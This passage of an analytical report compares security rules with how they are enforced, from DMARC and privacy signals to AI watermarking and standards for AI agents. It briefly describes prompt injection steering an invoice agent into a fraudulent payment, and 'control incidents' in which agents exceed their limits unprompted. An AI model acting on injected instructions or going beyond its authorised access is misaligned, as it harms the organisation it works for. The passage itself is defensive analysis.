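Much of the delay was administrative. The department published a five-level version of CMMC in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in November 2021, and then took almost three years to complete the main rule. Cost was also an obstacle, particularly for small suppliers. The case resembles the period between the two steamboat acts, when a usable boiler test existed but the law did not require it.

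Outside assessment also shares a problem with the 1838 act, because the supplier chooses and pays its assessor. CMMC's rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest by requiring accreditation and barring assessors from judging companies they have recently advised. Whether the rules are enough will depend partly on whether the government rechecks some certificates.

The inspector general's audit is strong evidence that the contract rule did not ensure compliance, but it does not show that the rule had no effect. The auditors looked at suppliers after the deadline and had no comparable group that was not subject to the rule, so the same companies might have been even less secure without it. The sample was also small and hand-picked, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all suppliers fell short.

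### Software suppliers and a rule the government withdrew

While the Defense Department was moving towards outside assessment, the rest of the government was introducing its own self-attestation rule. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, whose customers included federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies, in memorandum M-22-18, to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed secure development practices.

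The standard form for these statements was not ready until March 2024. An executive had to sign a statement that the company, among other things, protected the computers it built software on, kept track of components from outside sources and checked its code for vulnerabilities. A company could submit an outside assessment instead. The requirement took effect for critical software in June 2024 and for other covered software that September, more than three years after the executive order.

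In January 2025, President Biden ordered the government to start checking attestations against evidence from the companies. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the common attestation requirement in memorandum M-26-05. The requirement had applied to critical software for about 19 months.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) defends the change by calling the old process "unproven and burdensome" and arguing that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also says the process distracted agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks and that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have policies for judging whether these are secure. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that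 agencies may still use the attestation form. They may also write contracts requiring a supplier to provide a list of its software's components on request.

Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* agrees with the government that software security shouldn't mean ticking boxes, but warns that the rollback could undo what little consistency federal software security had begun to gain. Sonatype sells software security tools, so it may benefit from such rules. Its concern is still reasonable, because a supplier that once signed one form may now face different demands from each agency, and an agency with few security experts may ask for very little.

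OMB is right that the attestations were unproven, but its memorandum cites no evidence that they failed, and the tailored requirements that may replace them are equally unproven. The old rule would have been hard to evaluate because it covered critical software across the government at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group, and ended before a long record of breaches could accumulate. If some agencies keep the form and others drop it, researchers could compare breaches in the two groups, provided they account for differences in the agencies' software and ability to detect attacks.

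## Scans of whether deployed systems follow rules

Attestations and questionnaires depend on what organisations report about themselves, but outsiders can verify compliance with some rules directly. If a rule requires a website to encrypt its traffic, for example, anyone can connect to the site and check whether it does. A program can check thousands of sites this way and repeat the scan a few months later to see how compliance has changed. Scans also reach organisations that would never answer a questionnaire, but they work only if following or breaking the rule has some effect that outsiders can observe.

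### Encryption and email at US federal agencies

The US government ordered its agencies to adopt two security technologies that had already worked for years. One was HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or change it. In June 2015, OMB's memorandum M-15-13 gave agencies until the end of 2016 to make all their websites available only over HTTPS. They also had to turn on HSTS, a form of technical enforcement. Once a browser has received this setting from a site, it refuses to connect to that site without encryption.

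The other technology was DMARC, which stops people from sending email under someone else's domain name, such as irs.gov. An industry group published it in 2012. It works as follows:

1. An agency publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, a public key for checking its signatures, and a DMARC policy.
2. When a message arrives with the agency's domain as the sender, the recipient's mail server looks these up.
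3. The server checks whether the message came from a listed server or has a valid signature.
4. If neither is true, the server applies the policy. It delivers the message as usual under "none", treats it as suspicious under "quarantine" and refuses it under "reject".

In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued directive BOD 18-01, which gave agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC policy and a year to set it to "reject".

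DMARC policies have to be public because other mail servers need to read them, so security companies could check each agency's progress without its help. Agari, one of these companies, found a policy on 18% of federal domains when the order came out and on 63% three months later, according to Fortra's *Federal Government DMARC Adoption Surges* (2018). Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives a figure of 85% at the one-year deadline. Two competitors published lower figures, Proofpoint in *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* and Valimail in *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement* (2018).

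| Company | Domains scanned | Any DMARC policy, October 2017 | Any DMARC policy, October 2018 | Meeting the order, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 1,144 | 18% | 85% | 74% |
| Proofpoint | 1,311 | 20% | 74% | 60.5% |
| Valimail | 1,315 | – | – | 50% |

The companies used different lists of domains and different tests. Agari's 74% (851 domains, according to SecurityWeek, 2018) counts every domain with a "reject" policy. Proofpoint also required the list of approved servers, and Valimail published its count a week before the deadline. All three sell email security, so they had an incentive to emphasize how much work remained. Even so, all three scans found that at least half of the domains complied within about a year and at least a quarter did not. There was no comparison group of agencies without an order, but a rise from 18% to 63% in three months is hard to explain without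 the order.

Agencies took longer to encrypt their website connections. The 2017 order, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, stated that they had to make more progress on HTTPS, although the deadline in the 2015 memorandum had passed ten months earlier. By then DHS was scanning agency networks itself, and it found that the order's web security measures would fix seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities. Also in 2017, the .gov registry began adding new federal domains to a list built into browsers, so agencies no longer had to turn the setting on for each new website. Browsers refuse unencrypted connections to the listed domains from the first visit.

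DHS also used scanning successfully for another rule. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical vulnerability that DHS found in their internet-facing systems. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, scans confirmed that compliance had reached 87% by 2017. But GAO also found that DHS had no strategy for checking what agencies reported about some of its other directives.

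These orders count against the idea that rules run ahead of enforcement, because DMARC was five years old when the government required it. They were also unusually easy to apply, since the government had a complete list of its own domains and agencies could hardly argue that the orders didn't cover them. Their benefit was limited because a "reject" policy doesn't stop a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain name.

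### Two privacy signals

Private websites have more reason to resist a rule that costs them money. Many earn their income from advertising companies that track visitors from site to site. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask not to be tracked, by sending a short code with every page request. All the major browsers offered it, but no American law required websites to obey. California required them only to state how they responded.

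Most website privacy policies that mentioned the Do Not Track browser signal said the site would ignore it. Libert (2018), in *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection*, used a program to visit a million popular websites in October 2017 and collect the privacy policies of 207,000. The program searched the policies for the phrase "do not track", and Libert read a sample of the matches. About 7% of the policies discussed the signal, and 77% of those refused to honour it. Fewer than 2% of all policies therefore contained a clear promise to comply. Of 25 large tracking companies, nine mentioned the signal and only two offered even partial support. These figures measure promises rather than behaviour, but a company that honoured the signal would have had little reason to hide it.

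Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, in that the browser sends a code with each request, but GPC has legal backing. California's privacy law lets residents opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal data, and businesses that the law covers must treat the signal as a valid request. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) attributes Do Not Track's failure to its reliance on self-regulation, and notes that attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over GPC. California fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring the signal, and Disney later paid $2.75 million, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

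*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful measurement. The researchers' program visited 11,708 sites through a Los Angeles internet address. On each site it read the codes that record a visitor's choice for advertisers, sent the GPC signal, reloaded the page and read the codes again. A site passed if every code it used then showed that the visitor had opted out. The researchers checked 100 sites by hand and found that the program had read all the codes correctly.

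Among sites that shared data with trackers and used at least one of these codes, 44% passed in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. An earlier study found 12% in August 2022. It selected its sites differently, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in sample.

About two thirds of the sites that shared data had no such code, so the scan could not assess them. It was also hard to tell which sites the law covered. One test is whether a business handles the data of at least 100,000 Californian consumers. Hausladen and colleagues estimated from web traffic that 47% to 62% of the sites with trackers reached that threshold. The law might cover others because of their revenue, which a program can't determine by loading a page.

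A March 2026 scan looked at cookies, small files that sites store in the browser and advertisers use to recognise people. Libert's company, webXray, tested 7,587 sites with and without the signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026) reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. The failure rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). WebXray markets its product to lawyers who sue over privacy violations, so it gains from finding violations.

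Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products. Microsoft told The Markup that it does opt users out of sharing data for personalised advertising, but that some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes. The scan can't confirm or refute Microsoft's account, because it shows that a cookie was present but not what Microsoft did with it.

Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* tested whether retailers still target advertisements at users who turn on GPC. Testers visited 40 retailers' websites with GPC on, then looked for those retailers' advertisements on other websites. Twelve of the retailers (30%) still appeared to target the testers. The sample is small, and the testers could only infer why an advertisement appeared.

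Legal backing probably accounts for much of the difference between the two signals, since they convey similar requests in almost the same way. But in the larger scans, more than half of the sites still failed, even though the technology to comply was available. WebXray's engineers think slight changes to the tracking code would be enough. Hausladen and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on big publishers because they tend to use the same settings on all their sites.

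California has since passed a law requiring every browser to include an opt-out setting that a reasonable person can easily find, starting 1 January 2027 (Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). The law protects browser companies from liability when a website ignores the opt-out signal, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*. The law will therefore lead more people to send the signal, but it won't make any website obey it. In August 2026 the state's privacy agency voted to begin writing more detailed rules on how businesses must respond (Alston & Bird, 2026).

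A browser can also enforce part of the user's choice by blocking trackers. Hausladen and colleagues identified trackers with a list built into Firefox, which Firefox can also use to block them. Blocking doesn't depend on the tracker's cooperation, but it can't prevent a website from sending data to advertisers from its own servers.

### Bots and the robots.txt file

A website's owner can ask automated visitors to stay away by publishing a text file called robots.txt. For example, the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" ask OpenAI's training crawler, a program that collects web pages, not to open any page on the site. Like Do Not Track, the file is only a request, so a crawler can read it and still download everything.

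Many owners have added such requests. Restrictions on AI crawlers rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, most often targeting OpenAI's crawlers, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, a November 2026 study of start-up companies' websites. To learn whether crawlers comply, researchers publish test sites and check the visit records. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers used one site that disallowed all bots and another that listed each AI crawler by name, then waited six months, until March 2025. They also asked AI assistants, including ChatGPT, to open the pages, because an assistant that fetches a page for a user may behave differently from a crawler.

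Compliance with robots.txt varies by type of bot, so a single rate for all AI bots would not be very informative. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which summarises several studies of compliance, reports that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file, but that one study found only moderate compliance among AI bots. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment with bots that identified themselves honestly, in which compliance also varied by category.

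False identities make the measurements harder to interpret. A bot announces its name in a line of text that its operator can set to anything. If a visitor called GPTBot ignores the file, it may be an impostor. *Is Misinformation More Open?* reports that researchers attributed some breaches to impostors. A crawler posing as an ordinary browser causes the opposite error, because nobody counts it as a bot.

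In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites and sells bot blocking, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all bots, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's and that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request isn't a crawler. The second argument matters for agents in general, because it is debatable whether a file written for crawlers should stop an agent from reading a page that its user may read.

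Some website owners no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. This is technical enforcement, since its servers withhold the page, but they must first identify the bot. If they do so by looking for suspicious behaviour, they may also block a harmless agent shopping for its owner.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for identifying bots with digital signatures:

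1. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The website, or a company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to send the page, ask for payment or refuse.

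Adoption of Web Bot Auth is at an early stage. In a late 2026 review of 22 large technology and AI companies, Kochar and colleagues list OpenAI as using it and Google as testing it, and don't list it for the other 20. By comparison, they found 16 companies using the most common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

A signature shows who operates a bot but not whether the bot will behave well. STIR/SHAKEN signatures on phone calls have the same limit. The main benefit may be that websites no longer have to guess who operates a bot. A site owner could admit a few signed bots and block all other automated traffic, though a bot that imitates a human visitor well enough could still get in. Researchers could also measure each company's compliance with robots.txt more reliably, because an impostor couldn't produce the company's signature.

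### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

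Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the duty applied. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one obvious fake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then checked for two kinds of machine-readable mark, metadata (text stored in the image file alongside the picture) and invisible watermarks (patterns in the pixels that software can detect). They also read each system's documentation and any public code.

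Marks were found in images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of these systems marked only some of their images. Marks were much more common among companies that ran their own models (8 of 10 systems) than among the rest, which mostly relied on other companies' models (11 of 40). A mark that a developer adds in its own app doesn't automatically appear when another company uses the same model.

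The AI Act also requires people who make deep fakes with AI to disclose that they used AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether systems put a visible label in the image. Only four systems (8%) always did. Another five had labels that users could turn off or that appeared only in the free version.

The law did not yet require anything, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. Twelve systems used metadata, which is a weak mark because social media sites often remove it when someone uploads a picture. The scan may also have missed watermarks it could not read. Meta, for example, said that it used an invisible watermark but did not share the software to detect it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that Amazon offers a public detector, so companies can use watermarks without keeping the detection software private.

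A company can mark its output and still not comply with Article 50(2), which also requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. No number defines "robust". Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that this invites symbolic compliance. A company can improve its reputation cheaply by announcing a watermark. A strong watermark with a public detector costs more, lets attackers practise against the detector, and may drive users to competitors that don't mark their output. Without a shared test, outsiders can't tell a strong scheme from a weak one.

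Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday ran their own small test. They generated five samples each of text, audio, images and video with watermarks from Google or Meta, then made ordinary changes such as paraphrasing text, speeding up a recording or compressing an image.

| Type of content | Originals detected | Altered copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
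| Video | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The samples are too few for precise rates, and the researchers used openly available models because they couldn't test the companies' commercial products directly. But the difference between types is large enough that a regulator could reasonably demand more of image marks than of text marks. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday acknowledge that laws normally leave technical thresholds to later standards. The EU's code of practice on marking doesn't yet provide those thresholds. It names no single technique because none currently has all four required properties, and companies have to use their own tests until common ones exist.

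Their argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show that companies are complying only for appearances. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by August 2026. That month Anthropic announced that all its new Claude models would watermark their text and that users could not turn this off. The method slightly favours certain words, chosen with a secret key, when several words would fit. A detector with the same key counts how often those words appear.

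Many users objected to Claude's watermark, and some feared that it could identify them. *Watermarks Without Verification* sorts both sides' claims by what it would take to test them. Anyone can check that Claude's text contains no hidden characters, and people who looked found none. Researchers would need matching answers with and without the watermark to find out whether it makes Claude's answers worse, and only Anthropic can supply those. The fear of identification is the hardest to settle because Anthropic could use a different key for each customer and trace a text by trying the keys, and nothing in the text would reveal this. Anthropic denies that the watermark can identify anyone, but only an audit of its keys could confirm that.

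Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday could still test the general method by running Google's published version on two open models. Watermarking's effect on prose was no larger than the ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt. On programming tasks, one model's score fell by three points and the other's did not measurably change. The detector did little better than chance on code, because the next word in code is often fixed, which leaves few word choices for the watermarking key to influence. A provider could therefore watermark all its output and still produce much code that the detector could not reliably identify as AI-generated. Whether that satisfies the law depends on what "technically feasible" means.

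*Watermarking* (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a report of which changes a watermark survives and how often the detector is wrong. An auditor could then repeat the measurements. This would work much like exhaust tests for cars, if regulators agreed on which changes to test and what error rates to accept.

### Purposes and internal conduct

Some rules govern how data is used after it has passed beyond what any scanner can observe. For instance, Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy lets a website add a line to robots.txt that allows search engines to use its pages but refuses AI training. A crawler's visit looks the same whether the pages are later used for search or for training. The website's owner could plant an unusual sentence and later ask a model to complete it. A correct completion would be evidence of training, but a failure wouldn't rule training out, because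 a model can learn from a page without being able to repeat it.

Opt-out signals present the same difficulty. Hausladen and colleagues can record the code a website sends to pass on a visitor's refusal, but they can't see what the advertising company then does on its own computers. They note that regulators have no way to audit whether these companies stop using the data. Checking this would require employee testimony or access to internal records.

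Most rules for AI agents concern internal conduct too. An outsider who scans a firm's website can't find out whether its invoice agent has a $5,000 limit. The firm could let someone send the $9,000 test invoice, but that would be an audit done with permission, and it would test only one agent at a time.

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. According to that documentation, 19 products had a setting that requires approval before an agent acts, and 21 let customers limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach. Each control could apply to 28 of the products. The researchers did not test whether the settings work, and public documentation cannot show how many customers have turned them on.

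## The record of AI agent standards

Kochar and colleagues counted agent controls from the companies that sell the products. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published their own documents on AI since 2023, and anyone can check the provisions and date of each.

### General rules for AI

The earliest documents cover AI of every kind. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide with four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm with an invoice agent could use it to decide who is responsible for the agent, list what could go wrong, estimate how serious each risk is and choose a response. A firm that did this well might install a payment check, but the framework does not require one.

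ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, was published in December 2023. It has 38 controls on subjects such as policies, data, suppliers and the effects of AI on people. Certification adds some verification, mainly of how an organization manages AI.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding and includes some technical requirements. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. A tool that screens job applications, like the CV scorer in David C's example, counts as high-risk, but an agent that only pays invoices probably doesn't.

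The act states these requirements broadly and relies on European technical standards for the details. If a company follows the relevant standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, so here too a management standard came before an engineering one.

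The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies still had no standards to follow. The AI Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in 2026, moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules.

Companies under the AI Act can already build a stop button, but they have no agreed standard for how much resistance to attack is enough. The delay is therefore between a general rule and a detailed one. The postponements of the American exhaust limits look similar, but carmakers in 1970 knew exactly how clean their cars had to be and lacked a device to achieve it. The enforcement lag for these AI Act duties has not begun because the duties have not taken effect.

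### Guidance written for agents

Documents specifically about agents began to appear in 2025. That July the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agent products. Its requirements include safeguards that keep the agent within its authorised privileges and restrict unsafe use of tools. Outside testers attack the product at least once a quarter. These attacks are much closer to the $9,000 test invoice than an audit of management is, but they still have the weakness that Anderson saw in all break-in tests. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests, because it pays for the losses, but a company that sells certificates also wants vendors to pass.

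In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of the ten main risks for agents. The first is hijacking an agent's goal, for example by prompt injection. Others include misusing tools and abusing an agent's identity or privileges. Each entry describes attacks and countermeasures. Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that firms limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, install technical controls and teach users their responsibilities.

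NIST started two projects in February 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-written standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The second project began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They proposed to show in a laboratory how existing identity standards and commercial products could control agents inside a company. The project would leave agents from untrusted outsiders to a later stage.

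Much of the concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions for industry, including how a company should identify an agent, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and what would limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. According to Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but the demonstration was still only planned that November.

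In one response, members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect finer-grained answers from identity systems than current systems can give. Industry had also begun writing its own guidance. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March, while NIST was still collecting comments.

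In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published unusually cautious joint guidance from six national cyber agencies. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also acknowledge gaps in the available security tools and describe the relevant standards as immature. These statements, from agencies with no product to sell, give some support to the claim that enforcement lags behind the rules.

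*Back to the Future*, a blog post that NIST's identity team published in August, argues that most of the trouble with agents' access is decades old. Employees share their passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys that never expire and leave those keys in unprotected files. Existing standards would prevent much of this, so for these problems the post mainly calls on companies to use them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present instead of passwords. A second post in October, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, covered how companies should design the identity systems themselves.

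### NIST's control overlays

The most direct route from these general documents to specific technical requirements is NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It lists more than a thousand security and privacy measures, and US federal agencies must choose from it for most of their systems. A control overlay is a selection from such a catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. An overlay for agents would specify which measures matter most and how to apply them.

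The choice matters because the catalogue contains both paperwork and strict mechanisms. One of its controls is a reference monitor, defined by almost the same three requirements as Anderson's. None of NIST's standard selections for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems includes this control, so an agency can follow any of them without building a reference monitor. An overlay could require one for an agent that makes payments.

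On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) announced a concept paper for a series of AI overlays. The paper proposed one each for generative AI, predictive AI (such as a system that scores loan applications), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. On 8 January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop the following week. The outline was still a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before a first public draft.

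No draft for agents has followed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, still lists both agent overlays as proposed uses. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, more than 14 months after the concept paper. At the start of December, the page offered only the predictive AI outline for download. NIST may have begun with predictive AI because such systems are older and do less than agents. A loan-scoring model, for example, produces a number, while an agent can use a different set of tools every day.

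The October update changed only names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so the project was renamed from COSAiS to COSIS. The page uses the new term for ordinary chat assistants, so it doesn't mean that the systems are more intelligent than people. Older documents keep the old wording, so a search for "AI agent" can miss the newest federal guidance.

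For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices concerning "SI agents". It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes, or isolated environments, used in such tests. Several of the practices are technical, such as limiting an agent's network connections to an approved list where possible, sending the traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a way to cut the agent off quickly.

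These practices are a poor substitute for an overlay on office agents. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its limits without anyone directing it to. The agencies classify actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The fraudulent $9,000 payment would therefore not count as a control incident, although a payment check would stop it whether or not an attacker had instructed the agent.

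On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft gives security specialists a common vocabulary and matches attacks with ways to reduce the harm. An overlay could build on it, but the draft doesn't select controls from the catalogue.

Existing rules still apply to AI agents in federal agencies without the overlay. The catalogue's control on least privilege, for example, already covers programs that act on a user's behalf, which include agents. Agencies lack official advice on how to apply that control to software that chooses its own steps. As with the EU's standards, the delay is in writing detailed rules, and it doesn't show whether a suitable mechanism exists.

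### A mechanism that came before the official guidance

One part of agent security developed in a different order. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and use tools. A company can put an MCP server in front of its calendar or payment system, and any agent that follows the protocol can connect.

The first version had no standard method for deciding which agents could use a server. A revision in March 2025 added one, using OAuth, an authorization standard from 2012 that already let people connect an app to an online account without giving the app their password. Further revisions in June and November tightened it. In outline, it now works like this:

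1. An agent's software contacts a server without permission. The server refuses and replies with the address where the software can learn how to get permission.
2. The user logs in at an authorization service and approves particular kinds of access, called scopes, such as reading invoices.
3. The service issues a token that records the approved scopes and the server it is for. Tokens usually expire after a short time.
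4. The software attaches the token to every request. The server checks it each time, and refuses if the token has expired, belongs to another server or doesn't cover the action.

This is technical enforcement because the server refuses the request whatever the model has read. If a user has approved only reading invoices, the server will reject any attempt to pay one, even if an injected instruction tells the agent to do so. This protection blocks only actions outside the approved scope, so a token that allows payments in general would let the fraudulent payment through unless the server also checked the amount and the recipient.

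MCP had an authorization mechanism nine months before OWASP published its list and almost a year before NIST published its identity concept paper. Booth and colleagues list the protocol's use of OAuth among the existing standards their project could build on. Deployment came first in this case, then a mechanism, then official guidance on agents. This sequence is a counterexample to the idea that governance always comes first, although the general AI frameworks of 2023 predate all three.

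The protocol is a weaker counterexample if the mechanism has to be in general use. Authorization is optional, so a server can follow the specification without checking whether requests are authorized. Kochar and colleagues found that most large technology and AI companies use the protocol, but this shows little about how many use its authorization.

In an early survey in July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers reachable from the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a credential. Some may have been tests or harmless public services, and a server that lists its tools to anyone might still restrict who can run them. Knostic looked for exposed servers, so its sample left out private ones.

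Astrix Security examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers in a study published that October. It reported that 88% needed a credential, 53% relied on long-lived keys or similar fixed secrets, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Many of these credentials are for the server's connection to the service behind it rather than the agent's connection to the server. Many open-source servers also run on the user's computer, where the MCP specification doesn't call for OAuth. The 8.5% figure therefore probably understates OAuth use among servers that should use MCP's authorization.

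Both companies sell security products, and both studies date from the first seven months after authorization was added to the protocol. They show that authorization did not quickly become common after it was published, but they are too old to show how common it is at the end of 2026.

### The documents in order

Sorting these documents takes judgment, because none of them blocks anything by itself. In the table below, a text counts as technical enforcement if it specifies a blocking mechanism in enough detail for programmers to build compatible versions. It counts as verification if it mainly sets up outside tests of a product, and as governance if it mainly advises or directs people and organisations.

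| Date | Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Governance | Voluntary |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Governance, with audits of management | Voluntary certificate |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Governance, with some technical requirements | Law; high-risk duties postponed |
| March 2025 | MCP authorization | Technical enforcement | Optional part of a protocol |
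| July 2025 | AIUC-1 | Verification | Voluntary certificate |
| August 2025 | NIST overlays, concept paper | Governance | Plan |
| December 2025 | OWASP list of agent risks | Governance | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | NIST overlays, predictive AI outline | Governance | Discussion draft |
| January 2026 | Singapore's agent framework | Governance | Voluntary |
| February 2026 | NIST identity concept paper | Governance | Plan and questions |
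| February 2026 | NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Governance | Programme of work |
| May 2026 | Six agencies' joint guidance | Governance, with detailed technical advice | Voluntary |
| August and October 2026 | NIST identity posts | Governance | Advice |
| October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Governance, with technical advice | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | NIST classification of attacks | Governance | Draft |

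Thirteen of the 15 entries, including the first three, concern governance. This does not by itself confirm the complaint that rules have outrun enforcement, because standards bodies and governments mostly produce advice and requirements. A list of their publications will contain few enforcement mechanisms, however many exist. A vendor that adds a spending limit to its product, for example, may announce it only in a manual.

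The order also depends on what counts as an agent standard. The table omits OAuth, which dates from 2012, because it was not designed with AI in mind. If the table included it, the first entry would be an enforcement mechanism that predates the first governance framework by more than ten years. Companies also used most of the measures that the six agencies recommend, such as short-lived credentials and network restrictions, long before they had agents.

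Only one entry in the table is a law, and its relevant duties don't apply yet. The table therefore contains almost no cases of the most serious kind of lag, in which a binding rule is in effect but nobody can enforce it technically. Firms can ignore voluntary guidance they find impossible to follow, unless a customer or insurer insists on it.

Publication dates do not measure spending or use. A concept paper by four people and a payment system that takes a large team a year to build would each fill one row. The NIST framework's 2023 date does not show that any company with agents has followed it.

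### One requirement in each document

Least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access it needs for its task, is a good test of how specific the documents are. The principle is old and widely accepted, and it limits the damage a misled agent can do even if nobody can prevent prompt injection.

| Document | What it specifies about an agent's access |
|---|---|
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | No particular limits; the firm decides after assessing its risks |
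| EU AI Act | Resistance to attack in general, with no rule on permissions |
| Singapore's framework | Only the tools and data that the agent needs |
| OWASP list | Short-lived permissions for each task and separate limits for each tool |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards that keep the agent within its authorised privileges, with outside tests |
| NIST identity concept paper | An open question about how to set the limits |
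| Six agencies' guidance | Minimum access, temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and a check on every request |
| MCP authorization | The messages by which a server refuses a request outside the approved scopes |

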